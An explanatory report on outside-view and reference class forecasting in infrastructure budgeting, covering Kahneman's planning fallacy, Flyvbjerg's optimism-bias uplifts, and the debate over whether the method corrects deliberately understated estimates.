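# Outside-view forecasting and organisational optimism: does it work when managers want their projects approved?

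## What the outside view is and how a forecast is made from it

The outside view is a way of forecasting a project from the recorded results of similar past projects, leaving aside the details of its own plan. To forecast the cost of a new tram line, a city could take the inside view, pricing the track, vehicles and labour in the engineers' drawings and adding a margin for trouble. Or it could take the outside view, looking up how far earlier tram lines ran over budget and expecting a similar overrun. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew this distinction in the 1970s. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later used it to develop a budgeting procedure called reference class forecasting, which the UK Department for Transport adopted for large transport projects in 2004.

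The department had a persistent problem with cost overruns. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) reported average overruns of 20.4% on roads, 33.8% on bridges and tunnels and 44.7% on rail, with no improvement over 70 years despite better data and models. Cost overrun here means the actual construction cost minus the cost estimated at the decision to build, as a percentage of that estimate, adjusted for inflation. One likely reason for the overruns is that the people who estimate such projects often want them to go ahead, and it is unclear whether a forecasting method can do much about that.

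### A textbook that took eight years

The best-known illustration of the outside view is a failure of Kahneman's own. In the 1970s he persuaded officials in Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools should teach judgment and decision making, and he assembled a team to write the textbook. Its members were schoolteachers, a few of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, a curriculum specialist who headed the School of Education at the Hebrew University. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had written a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters and had run some trial lessons. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes asking everyone to write down, before any discussion, how long it would take to get a finished draft to the ministry. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

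He then asked Fox to think of other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch and recall how they had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When asked how the present team compared in skills and resources, Fox said it was below average, "but not by much."

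None of the team would have chosen to spend six more years on a project with a 40% chance of failure, but after a few minutes of discussion they carried on anyway. They finished the book eight years later. By then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman was most struck that Fox had known all this when he wrote down an estimate of about two years. When Kahneman told the story to technology executives, in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking* (2007), one of them suggested that Fox had been tactful. Kahneman disagreed, saying that Fox had the statistics in his head but had never connected them with his own project.

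The story is weak evidence, as Kahneman has acknowledged. He calls the accuracy of the outside forecast "surely a fluke", and in 2007 he admitted to having told the story so often that he could not say whether he remembered the event or the telling. Fox was also working from memory. A proper test needs experiments or a hindcast, which applies a forecasting method to finished projects using only data available before they began.

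Fox's answer was useful because it covered the whole spread of outcomes, including the failures, which an average would hide. If four teams in ten never finish, no deadline, however distant, gives a typical team an 80% chance of delivering.

### Why plans come out too short

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department that became a journal paper in 1979, distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. A forecaster who works from the parts of the specific problem takes an "internal approach", and one who asks how long similar projects usually last takes an "external approach". These were later called the inside view and the outside view.

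They called the result of ignoring distributional information the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate time, cost and risk while knowing that similar work has usually overrun. Their main example was scientists and writers, who have long experience of missing deadlines but go on setting equally tight ones. Another example was engineers' estimates of how long it would take to repair power stations. They accepted that wishful thinking sometimes plays a part, but said the fallacy often appears even where people are penalised for guessing low.

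Planners underestimate delays partly because they overlook how small risks combine. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If there are ten such hazards, each independent and with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65%. A planner who considers them one at a time can reasonably dismiss each as unlikely and still be wrong about the opening date. Adding a few months for delays is seldom enough, because people start from their original estimate and adjust it too little. An outside-view forecast is based on how late similar buildings have tended to be, so it doesn't require the planner to predict which hazards will occur.

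Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attributed the inside view to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. According to Kahneman and Tversky, close acquaintance with a case and deep involvement in it both strengthen that impression, which is a problem for project teams because they have plenty of both. The wording of the question also affects which view a forecaster takes. Asking what a project will cost encourages the forecaster to break the total into components, whereas asking by what percentage it will exceed its budget brings overruns on other projects to mind. The budgeting method that Flyvbjerg later developed uses this change from total cost to percentage overrun.

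### Promoters, approvers and two kinds of optimism

The textbook team had nobody to impress, because its members wrote their guesses privately and ministry officials already liked the idea. But large public projects usually begin with a promoter, the person or body that proposes a project and gains if it goes ahead, and an approver, who decides whether to fund it. In the British system of 2004, a local authority that wanted a new tram prepared a business case. The Department for Transport ruled on schemes costing more than £5 million, and those above £40 million needed the Treasury's approval. The promoter supplied the base estimate, which is the cost figure before any outside-view adjustment.

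A base estimate can be too low because the promoter sincerely expects things to go well, or because the promoter has deliberately lowered it to win funding over competing projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, calls the first cause optimism bias, an involuntary predisposition to judge future events more favourably than experience warrants. He calls the second strategic misrepresentation and describes it as lying. He expects to find both in large, complex projects. Either can produce the same overrun, so the size of an overrun doesn't show which cause was responsible.

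An overrun does not prove that anybody was biased, because it can result from a selection effect. Estimates err in both directions, and if approvers favour projects that look cheap, they will tend to pick those whose costs were underestimated. Approved projects will then overrun on average even if estimators as a group are neither too hopeful nor dishonest.

The vocabulary sets a trap here, because "optimism bias" has at least three meanings in this literature. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, sorts them out:

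- For the UK Treasury it is a measure of how far actual cost and duration exceed the estimate, whatever the reason.
- For Flyvbjerg it is sincere error, as distinct from strategic misrepresentation.
- For Kahneman, in correspondence with Park in 2015, it covers any over-optimism, honest or intentional.

When British officials add an "optimism bias uplift" to a budget, they are correcting for the whole historical gap between estimate and outcome, so the size of the uplift is not evidence about anyone's psychology. Kahneman and Flyvbjerg both recommend the outside view as a remedy for optimism bias, but they mean slightly different things by the term. From here on, this report uses it in Flyvbjerg's narrow sense.

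### Pulling an intuition towards the average

Kahneman and Tversky's procedure combines intuition with the record of similar past cases. They work through the example of a publisher who wants to know how many copies a manuscript will sell.

The forecaster first chooses a class of comparable books and finds how their sales were distributed. Suppose the average is 4,000 copies. An editor who has read the manuscript then gives an intuitive estimate of 12,000. The next step is to judge how well such intuitions have predicted sales in the past, expressed as a correlation, r. If the editor's impressions have had no bearing on sales, r is 0, and if they have predicted sales perfectly, it is 1. The last step shrinks the distance between the intuition and the class average by that factor:

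forecast = class mean + r × (intuitive estimate − class mean)

With r at 0.6 the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

Few publishers keep the records needed to calculate r, so Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking the editor how often he would correctly pick which of two manuscripts will sell more. If his answer is a proportion p, then 2p − 1 is a rough estimate of r. Being right 80% of the time gives 0.6, and being right half the time, which is no better than chance, gives 0.

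The formula corrects for people's tendency to make forecasts as extreme as their impressions. An editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of its rivals will predict sales in the top 5%. Similarly, an impression two standard deviations above average becomes a sales forecast two standard deviations above average. But if the correlation between impressions and sales, r, is only 0.6, the best linear forecast is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above average. Forecasts made without this reduction are too extreme at both ends, so high ones usually turn out to be overestimates and low ones underestimates.

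The same calculation works for the textbook. If teams that finished took 8 years on average, the team's intuitive estimate is 2 years, and r is 0.2, the forecast is 8 + 0.2 × (2 − 8), or 6.8 years. An r of 0.2 corresponds to guessing correctly 60% of the time which of two teams will finish first.

A companion formula gives the range for a single case. Under standard assumptions, including a normal distribution, it is the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − r²). Inside knowledge with an r of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8%, which Kahneman and Tversky's students found hard to believe. With an r of 0.2, it narrows the range by 2%.

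The 6.8-year forecast is far better than 2 years, but it is still shorter than any case Fox could remember, even though he ranked this team slightly below average. The forecast still contains an error, and a check that Kahneman and Tversky proposed for another purpose shows what it is. The check compares the share of past cases that made a stronger impression than this one with the share that had a better outcome than the one predicted. If the two shares agree, the forecaster has been matching the prediction to the impression, and the formula applies. In the textbook case they are far apart, since a little over half the earlier teams looked stronger, yet none had finished in two years. The team did not think itself exceptional. It probably guessed two years because an inside view of a textbook project produces that estimate, and the other teams might well have guessed the same.

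If everyone's intuitive estimates are too low by a similar amount, shrinking the gap by four-fifths leaves a fifth of the shared error in place. Removing the rest requires a record of what past teams predicted and what then happened. Kahneman and Tversky presented their steps as suggestions that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. Budget forecasters have mostly used past overruns instead.

### From past overruns to a budget

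A tunnel and a suburban railway are easier to compare by the percentage by which each exceeded its budget than by their costs in pounds, because the percentage reflects how realistic the planning was. Flyvbjerg (2004) sets out the forecasting procedure in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, guidance written with the consultancy COWI for the Department for Transport.

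1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of completed projects broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable. Flyvbjerg's minimum is normally ten.
2. Calculate the cost overrun of each project and arrange the results from lowest to highest. Among 172 road schemes, for instance, 40% overran by 10% or less, and 80% overran by 32% or less.
3. Place the new project in that distribution. This calls for some judgment, and Flyvbjerg concedes that the judgment is itself open to optimism. The default is to treat the project as an ordinary member of the class.

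The approver then decides how much risk of overrun to accept, and that choice fixes the uplift, the percentage to add to the base estimate:

budget = base estimate × (1 + uplift)

A P50 budget has a 50% chance of covering the final cost, and a P80 budget has an 80% chance. The P80 uplift for roads is 32% because four-fifths of past road schemes overran by 32% or less. The uplifts in Flyvbjerg's guidance apply to estimates made at the decision to build, in constant prices.

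| Type of project | Projects in class | P50 | P60 | P70 | P80 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 24% | 27% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 45% | 51% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 26% | 34% | 55% | 83% |

A motorway with a base estimate of £100 million gets a budget of £115 million at P50 and £132 million at P80. A £300 million metro gets £420 million at P50 and £471 million at P80. Flyvbjerg's own worked example gives £504 million for the metro at P80, both in the 2004 guidance and in the 2006 paper. That figure is an error, because it applies the table's 68% uplift for P90 instead of its 57% uplift for P80.

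Which percentile to use depends on who is paying. Flyvbjerg recommends P80 or higher for a stand-alone project with no other money to draw on, and P50 for a funder with many projects, where savings on some can cover overruns on others. But P50 is the median, and a funder with a large portfolio needs the mean, which is higher when a few projects go badly wrong. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), which compiled the Department for Transport's later data, gives a median rail overrun of 19% and a mean of 30%, even after trimming the most extreme cases. A department that gave a hundred £100 million rail schemes the median uplift would set aside £11.9 billion and, if the schemes overran as those in the data did, spend about £13 billion.

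Budgets are less certain early in a project's life, so an estimate made before the decision to build needs a larger uplift, but in 2004 Flyvbjerg lacked good enough data to say how much larger. After approval, he reduced the uplift in proportion to the share of the budget spent. A rail project that starts with a 40% uplift and has spent 30% of its budget keeps 70% of that uplift, or 28%.

The first recorded use of the method was in Edinburgh in October 2004. Transport Initiatives Edinburgh, a company owned by the city council, was promoting a second tram line, with the Scottish Executive as a main funder. Its business case had a base cost of £255 million plus £64 million, about 25%, for contingency and optimism bias, or roughly £320 million in total. The engineering consultancy Ove Arup reviewed the case for a committee of the Scottish Parliament and applied the rail uplifts to the same base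 cost. The result was £357 million at P50 (the median) and £400 million at P80, so the promoter's total was below even the median. Arup thought its figures were probably low, because the line had not yet reached the stage for which Flyvbjerg had calculated the uplifts. Arup was working for the approver's side, but its outside-view forecast started from the promoter's base cost.

### Which past projects to count

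The figures in the table depend on which projects were put in each class. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate this difficulty with a new novel, which can be classed with other books by the same author, books on the same subject or hardback novels in general. Each class gives a different average. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there may be only a few of them, and the new one could easily fall outside their range. Hardback novels are plentiful, but many have little in common with the new book.

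A narrower reference class is more relevant to the planned project, but it contains fewer projects, so its distribution is estimated less reliably, especially at the high percentiles. The P90 uplift of 83% for bridges and tunnels, for example, is based on 34 projects and depends on the three or four with the largest cost overruns. In a class of ten, only two projects lie above the 80th percentile.

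Flyvbjerg handled the trade-off by pooling projects unless a statistical test found a significant difference between them. This is persuasive for roads, where he compared 128 British schemes with 44 foreign ones and found no significant difference. For rail, he had only three British projects to compare with 43 foreign ones. A test with so few British projects would miss all but very large differences, and Flyvbjerg himself wanted it repeated with more data.

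More data came with the 2020 update, and the rail uplifts moved.

| Rail class | Projects | P50 | P80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg, 2004 | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Oxford Global Projects, all countries | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Oxford Global Projects, UK only | 18 | 12% | 68% |

For the £300 million metro, the P50 budget is £420 million, £357 million or £336 million, depending on the reference class. The P80 uplift varies less, from 57% to 68%. The median overrun is more likely to have fallen because the mix of projects changed than because the measurement did. The 2020 figures compare outcomes with estimates that exclude contingency, and the 2004 figures do not, but excluding contingency makes the estimates smaller and the overruns larger, so it cannot explain the fall.

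The projects in a reference class must resemble the one being forecast, however many records are available. Oxford Global Projects excluded records of 5,294 completed projects from Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, from its class for new lines. Most were maintenance or enhancement work, and their median size was £650,000. The consultancy suggested £7 million as the dividing line between such jobs and new construction. Its review of earlier studies concluded that the method outperforms others only when the class is large enough and similar enough to the planned project, and the projects themselves are big enough. It treated 20 to 30 similar projects as a workable number.

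A forecaster can compromise between a broad class and a narrow one by keeping the broad class and giving the closest matches more weight. Suppose that of ten past rail schemes, the two most like the new one overran by 60% and 50%, and the other eight by 20% each. The plain average is 27%, and the average of the two close matches is 55%. Counting each close match three times gives 35%. This weighting reduces the effective sample size, since the ten projects then carry about as much information as seven and a half weighted equally. Somebody also has to decide what counts as similar, and Flyvbjerg warns that any discretion over the approach lets optimism back in. He accepted limited discretion for mixed projects, such as a metro with a large IT component, which can be split so that each part receives the uplift for its own type.

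Some projects have no obvious reference class. Flyvbjerg argues that most of these are new only to the people building them, as when a city builds its first metro though many other cities already have one, and that the outside view helps most in such cases. Genuinely new technology is harder to forecast this way, and no reference class can predict a result more extreme than any in its record.

Outside transport construction, the 2004 figures were much rougher. For IT systems, Flyvbjerg had to borrow a range of 10% to 200%, without an underlying distribution, from a study that the consultancy Mott MacDonald had done for the Treasury. For stations and terminals, he had a range of 4% to 51%. He lacked the data to offer uplifts for construction time or benefits. By 2020 there were figures for both. In 132 rail projects, the median benefit shortfall was 30%. The 5,303 IT projects in the update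 had a median cost overrun of zero, a P80 of 50% and a mean of 42%, so a typical IT project comes in on budget but a minority overrun severely.

### What the new estimate must have in common with the old ones

The budget rule assumes that the ratio of final cost to estimate in past projects will hold for the new one. If the median rail project in the class ended up costing 1.4 times its estimate, the rule multiplies the new estimate by 1.4. The assumption holds only if the new estimate was made in the same way as the old ones, at the same stage, with the same items included and with about the same degree of optimism. Flyvbjerg states this condition in the guidance, which requires the new budget to be established "in a similar manner" to those in the class.

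The condition can easily fail because of contingency. Suppose past rail estimates left it out and the new one includes 10%. The metro's base estimate becomes £330 million and the P50 budget £462 million, which counts the same risks twice. Flyvbjerg could not rule this out for his own reference class, because he had no information on how much contingency the old budgets contained. He knew only that British highway planners had once added a standard 10% and had since moved to quantified risk assessment, which prices each risk separately. He said to apply the uplift on top of a standard budget that included its standard contingency. It is cleaner to remove contingency from every estimate, as Oxford Global Projects did. The current guidance, the Department for Transport's *TAG A1.2 Cost Estimation*, keeps base cost, quantified risk assessment and optimism bias separate and has a section on reconciling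 the last two.

Flyvbjerg would let promoters use a smaller uplift only with evidence that their team estimates significantly better than the teams behind the projects in the class, and he would require a larger one if the evidence showed that they estimate worse. He would reduce uplifts across an industry only if audits of finished projects showed that overruns had fallen.

The condition does not require the old estimates to have been honest. If earlier promoters understated their costs by a fifth, the recorded overruns already reflect that, and the uplift will correct a new estimate understated by a fifth just as it corrects honest optimism. The correction goes wrong when the degree of understatement changes. The promoter of the £300 million metro might instead submit £240 million, either because a new estimator is inexperienced or because the promoter knows about the uplift and has lowered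 the estimate to offset it. The P50 budget would then drop from £420 million to £336 million, and nothing in the reference class would reveal the £84 million shortfall.

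## The case that the outside view corrects optimism whatever its cause

An approver usually can't tell whether a promoter's low estimate is hopeful or dishonest. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, a professor of business strategy at the University of Sydney, argue that the approver can correct the estimate without finding out. If similar projects have mostly overrun by about 40%, the new one will probably do much the same, whatever caused the earlier overruns. Their joint writing is mostly about company investment, but *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) applies the argument to public works and is its fullest statement.

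### Optimism without lies

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo traced over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view. Ten years later, in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Delusions of Success* (2003), they described how organisations add to the optimism. A company has money for only some of the projects its managers propose, so each division presents its own projects as attractively as it can. This inflates the forecasts, and the winning proposals tend to be the most over-optimistic.

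Competition for funding favours optimists even when everyone is honest. Suppose two managers propose equally good factories, and one sincerely expects to finish in 18 months and the other in 24. Headquarters will probably fund the first. Something similar happens with careers. Kahneman observes that optimistic people are over-represented among entrepreneurs and political and military leaders, who got there by seeking challenges and taking risks. *Kahneman on risks from excess confidence and optimism* (2024) reproduces his account of a study of chief financial officers. Those who were most confident and optimistic about the S&P share index were also over-optimistic about their own firms, which went on to take more risk than others. Finance chiefs don't win budgets by misjudging the stock market, so at least their optimism about the index was probably sincere.

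Lovallo and Kahneman observed that organisations tend to interpret pessimism as disloyalty and that colleagues shun people who keep bringing bad news. An engineer who doubts a schedule and keeps quiet hasn't lied, but the board sees the schedule without the doubts. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2011), in *Before You Make That Big Decision*, warn that teams often claim to be unanimous when they present a proposal to their superiors. The agreement may be genuine, the leader may have imposed it, or the team may have converged on whatever seemed to be gaining support.

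*Groupthink* (2013) gives one economic model of how denial spreads. People in the model feel good or bad now about the future they expect, which tempts them to ignore bad news. The temptation spreads when one person's denial harms the others, because a colleague who makes the project worse by refusing to face a problem also makes the truth more unpleasant for everyone else.

Plans also act as anchors. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. In another experiment, researchers varied the listing price of a house by up to 11% either way. Estate agents who inspected the house shifted their valuations with the listing price but insisted that it had no effect on them. The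 figures in a project plan are far more persuasive than a number from a wheel of fortune, and managers who add a contingency are still adjusting from them.

The RAND Corporation studied 44 pioneering chemical plants owned by firms such as 3M, du Pont and Texaco. On average, the plants cost more than twice their initial estimates, and managers kept underestimating the cost of completion at every later stage. Anchoring would explain the repeated underestimates, but so would managers deliberately lowering their figures to keep a project from being cancelled.

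Managers can also overlook their rivals in good faith. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony describe a sales team that proposed cutting prices without considering that competitors would probably start a price war. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, the consultant Tim Koller describes well-known companies that set annual targets with little regard for what was happening in their markets.

Self-interest can distort a forecast without the forecaster noticing. Kahneman and colleagues cite research on physicians who sincerely believe that their decisions cannot be bought but still favour their own interests. They consider self-deception and rationalisation more common in business than deliberate lying. McKinsey's *Better forecasting for large capital projects* likewise reports "little, if any, truly malicious manipulation". The firm's consultants more often saw managers put their division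 or their boss ahead of the company. Neither source gives a count, and executives are unlikely to admit to hired advisers that they lied.

### The argument from past results

An approver who tried to deal with each of these causes separately would need to know how much each had contributed to the estimate in hand. The outside view skips that step, by the following argument:

1. For each finished project in a reference class, the gap between estimate and outcome reflects everything that made the estimate wrong, including wishful thinking, anchoring, deliberate shading and bad luck.
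2. The new estimate comes from the same kind of process and is subject to the same causes to about the same degree.
3. The new estimate will therefore probably miss by about as much as the old ones did.
4. An approver can measure how far the old estimates missed without knowing why.
5. So the approver can correct the new estimate without knowing the promoter's motives.

Rail overruns are about twice as large as road overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this is partly because rail promoters compete for discretionary grants, which rewards flattering figures, while road builders usually draw on a block grant. They also think road planners learn more because they build more often. Someone who weighed these reasons differently, or proposed others, would still get the same uplifts from the same records.

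The outside view also lets an approver correct for optimism without questioning the team's motives. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise executives never to ask a team directly whether self-interest has affected its proposal, because the question sounds like an attack on the team's integrity. An approver can ask how long the last six factories took to build without implying any such accusation.

### How much of a low estimate gets through

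The second premise is the most doubtful, and some versions of the method depend on it more than others. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say the method replaces manipulated estimates of the current project with the real outcomes of past ones, but their worked example only partly replaces the estimate. They suppose that rail projects in the reference class cost $7 billion on average, the intuitive estimate for the new line is $4 billion, and the correlation between such estimates and outcomes is 0.6. Kahneman and Tversky's formula then gives 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion.

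Suppose the promoter has influenced that estimate and can get it down to $3 billion. The effect on the forecast depends on how the forecaster uses the class:

| Method | Forecast from a $4 billion estimate | Forecast from a $3 billion estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Use the average cost of past projects | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Shrink the estimate towards that average (r = 0.6) | $5.2 billion | $4.6 billion |
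| Add a 40% uplift to the estimate | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion |

Only the first method makes no use of the promoter's figure. It is also the crudest, since an average of $7 billion is a poor guide to the cost of a line half as long as most in the class. A forecaster can partly correct for this by using unit costs, such as the cost per kilometre, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues include among the outcomes a class can record. The promoter then supplies only the length of the line, which the approver can check on a map.

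The uplift, which the British government chose, accounts for the new project's size and design but is the most exposed to manipulation.

Motive still matters in one respect. A promoter who chose an estimate to win approval has a reason to change it on hearing that the ministry will add 40%, but an honest optimist has none.

### What the records must contain

The first premise requires honest records of both the estimate and the outcome. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, finding good projects with valid data is the hardest and slowest part of the method, and the results are only as good as the data.

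A record can mislead even if every figure in it is accurate. Suppose a city approves a tram at £200 million, revises the budget to £260 million a year later and eventually spends £280 million. The overrun is 40% against the approved budget and about 8% against the revised one. If a reference class measures overruns against revised budgets, its uplift will be far too small to correct the estimate of the next promoter who understates a cost.

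Records of past projects also disappear. Park tried to compare British projects from before and after the government adopted reference class forecasting, but the files on the earlier ones no longer existed because official policy was to keep them for only about six years after the last entry. Even a complete archive of finished projects omits those that their promoters abandoned. Fox recalled that 40% of curriculum teams had abandoned theirs.

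### Who has to want the forecast

In messages to Park on 26 November and 17 December 2015, which Park paraphrases, Kahneman said that the outside view tends to reduce every kind of human bias, including strategic misrepresentation, as long as independent agencies carry out the check. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view bypasses strategic bias, but doubts that promoters who benefit from inaccurate forecasts will want to use it. Kahneman's condition largely answers that doubt, because promoters would not carry out the check themselves. The two men's positions are therefore closer than Park suggests when he presents the messages as a disagreement with Flyvbjerg.

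Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony had already proposed a similar rule for companies. They think asking a team to revise its own estimate is not enough, so the decision-maker must take the outside view and be truly separate from the team that made the proposal. In one of their examples, a finance chief reviews a large investment in a factory. She can list similar investments and have the team look up how long each took. If she finds that the team based its budget on an earlier project, she can confront the team with a figure she has worked out from investments in other divisions.

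Executives often lose this independence without noticing. They pick team members whose opinions they already know, or let their own preference show while the team is still working. Kahneman and his co-authors say a common warning sign is that people have started carrying out the project before anyone has formally approved it. By then the executive is effectively part of the team that wants the project, and can judge the forecast no more independently than its other members.

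The evidence that the outside view corrects optimism in companies is thin. Kahneman and colleagues cite a McKinsey study of more than 1,000 major investments, in which organisations that worked to reduce bias earned returns up to seven percentage points higher. But that result concerns efforts to reduce bias in general, and well-run companies may both examine their decisions more carefully and earn more for other reasons.

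McKinsey also reports that a film company improved its forecasts by more than 135% when it predicted a film's success from many past films, weighted by how similar moviegoers judged them to be, instead of from a single similar film. This compares a good outside view with a poor one, and doesn't show what happens when a producer is trying to get a film approved. *Behavioral strategy in the wild* (Borchardt, Kamzabek and Lovallo, 2022) cites reference class forecasting in large infrastructure projects as an example of behavioural research with proven practical value.

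Companies also have a reason not to correct only their forecasts. The 1993 article described two opposing errors, timid choices and bold forecasts. Managers are too cautious because they judge each gamble by itself, forgetting that gains and losses partly average out over many projects. Optimism may offset some of this caution. If a company makes its forecasts realistic but its managers remain as afraid of failure as before, they could turn down projects worth doing. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony suggest that the executive should openly share responsibility for the risk.

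The textbook team had no such executive, and it ignored an outside view it had asked for. Nobody was lying, and several members knew a great deal about forecasting. According to the 1993 article, whose account *Kahneman's planning anecdote* reproduces, none of them questioned whether Fox's figures applied to their project. "Facing the facts can be intolerably demoralizing," Kahneman and Lovallo wrote. Nobody was willing to say that the team should give up, so the members stopped discussing the forecast.

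In Kahneman's later account, the forecast gave the members no immediately compelling reason to quit. They felt they were making good progress, and the figures were about other people's projects. Only the members could act on the forecast that day, and they had already put a year into the book.

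## The case that it fails when the optimism is deliberate

The textbook team ignored an outside view even though its members had nothing to lose by being realistic except their plans. Flyvbjerg's objection concerns promoters who could lose their funding if they forecast realistically. He made it in December 2003, when the editor of the *Harvard Business Review* invited him to comment on Lovallo and Kahneman's article. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) recalls that the editor thought Flyvbjerg and Kahneman were explaining the same overruns with different theories, and wanted to know which was right.

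### A letter about cooked forecasts

In a comment on Lovallo and Kahneman's *Delusions of Success*, Flyvbjerg (2003) praised their account of over-optimism but said they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started, which he called the Machiavelli factor. Lovallo and Kahneman described the pressure on managers to exaggerate but treated the result as optimism. Flyvbjerg argued that a manager who changes a forecast because of such pressure is deceiving people. He thought their analysis was valid mainly where political pressure was insignificant.

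His main argument was that transport forecasters' errors had stayed the same size over the 70 years his data covered. He could believe that beginners were over-optimistic, but not that whole professions of specialists had failed to learn for decades. Executives faced heavy pressure to produce rosy forecasts and only minor penalties for doing so. Many of the specialists came from outside the organisation, as Lovallo and Kahneman recommended, but that hadn't helped, perhaps because a consultant who wants another contract shares the client's motives.

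Kahneman and Lovallo answered that people, including experts, often don't learn from their own mistakes or anyone else's. Seymour Fox, for example, knew how other curriculum teams had fared and still guessed two years for his own. Flyvbjerg and colleagues partly accepted this in 2009, writing that a large project is often a once-in-a-career decision for the executive in charge. If so, decades of similar errors could come from sincere optimism among executives, though this is less plausible for consultants who forecast for a living. In *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009), Flyvbjerg nevertheless returned to the learning argument and rejected optimism bias as the "primary and single cause" of the errors.

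The letter concluded that executives who are fooling themselves will welcome the outside view because they want accurate forecasts, while those who are falsifying the figures have little incentive to accept it.

### Analysts who are expected to be advocates

Martin Wachs, a planning professor at the University of California, observed in *When Planners Lie With Numbers* (1989) that the most effective planner is sometimes one who can "cloak advocacy in the guise of scientific or technical rationality". His *Ethics and Advocacy in Forecasting for Public Policy* (1990) describes the conflict behind this. The law and the public expect forecasters to help people choose between courses of action, but the forecasters' superiors and clients expect a document that justifies a choice they have already made for political reasons. Many forecasters find this conflict deeply distressing.

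Refusing to go along with a distorted forecast could end a career. *Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game* (Lave, 1991) quotes Wachs as knowing of at least five people who were fired by their employers and blacklisted by their profession because they had objected to "revising" a forecast or had told newspapers about a distorted one. One consultant Wachs interviewed defended himself by saying he was at least less dishonest than some of his rivals.

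Lave, an economist, also explained how a forecaster can reach the desired answer without inventing a number. Ridership models need assumptions, such as how strongly passengers react to fares, and each has a range of reasonable values. A forecaster can take the most favourable end of several ranges at once, which one practitioner called "compound optimism". If four independent assumptions each have a one-in-five chance of turning out as favourably as the forecaster assumed, the chance that all four do is 1 in 625. A reviewer who checks the assumptions one at a time may find nothing to object to, but comparing the forecast with the ridership of earlier lines would show that it is extreme.

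Clients may even reward optimistic forecasts. In *Political Aspects of Forecasting*, a talk to American transport forecasters, Wachs (2009) described consultants who forecast 202,000 daily riders for the Miami subway, which actually carried 36,700. The same firm later won the forecasting work for the Los Angeles subway because of its "track record of success", and Wachs suggested that success meant getting the project built. A forecaster whose realistic figures stop a project gets no such record, because nobody can check a forecast for a line that was never built.

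Some people who distort forecasts believe in what they are doing. Lave describes planners so sure that people ought to use public transport that they keep adjusting their assumptions until the ridership looks right. Other planners say they understate costs to save public money, because contractors would use up a larger budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report this defence but reject it, because a false estimate can start a project that isn't worth building or displace a better one.

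Brinkman (2003), in *The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters*, a dissertation that Wachs supervised, doubted that corruption was the usual explanation for biased forecasts. In interviews with 29 forecasters in the United States and Canada, Brinkman found that those most likely to introduce bias assumed their work had little effect on policy and protected their self-respect with evasions and excuses. The sample wasn't random, so it can't show how common this is. But forecasters who think their forecasts don't matter have hardly more reason than dishonest ones to look for a better method.

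### Why a city won't correct its forecast alone

In his 2006 paper, Flyvbjerg used the end of the letter to argue about where the outside view would catch on. People who are honestly trying to predict something have no reason to oppose a method that improves their predictions, so the barriers to it are low. Cities competing for scarce national rail funds do have a reason to oppose it, because a city that corrects its forecast will lose to the others unless they all do the same. In that situation, he wrote, "the demand for accuracy is simply not there".

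Flyvbjerg attached no numbers to this, but a game with invented payoffs shows how it works. Two cities each want a metro, and the ministry can fund only one. Both cities have a base estimate of £300 million and know that the real cost will be about £420 million. Each can submit £300 million, or add a 40% uplift and submit £420 million. The ministry funds the cheaper bid and tosses a coin if the bids are equal. Winning is worth 10 points to a city, or 8 if the metro then overruns, because an overrun causes the city some embarrassment and expense. Losing is worth 0.

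| Average payoff (City A, City B) | B submits £300m | B submits £420m |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits £300m** | 4, 4 | 8, 0 |
| **A submits £420m** | 0, 8 | 5, 5 |

If B submits £300 million, A gets 4 points by doing the same and nothing by correcting. If B corrects, A gets 8 by submitting £300 million and 5 by correcting too. Submitting £300 million is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both submit £300 million and average 4 points, although each would average 5 if both corrected.

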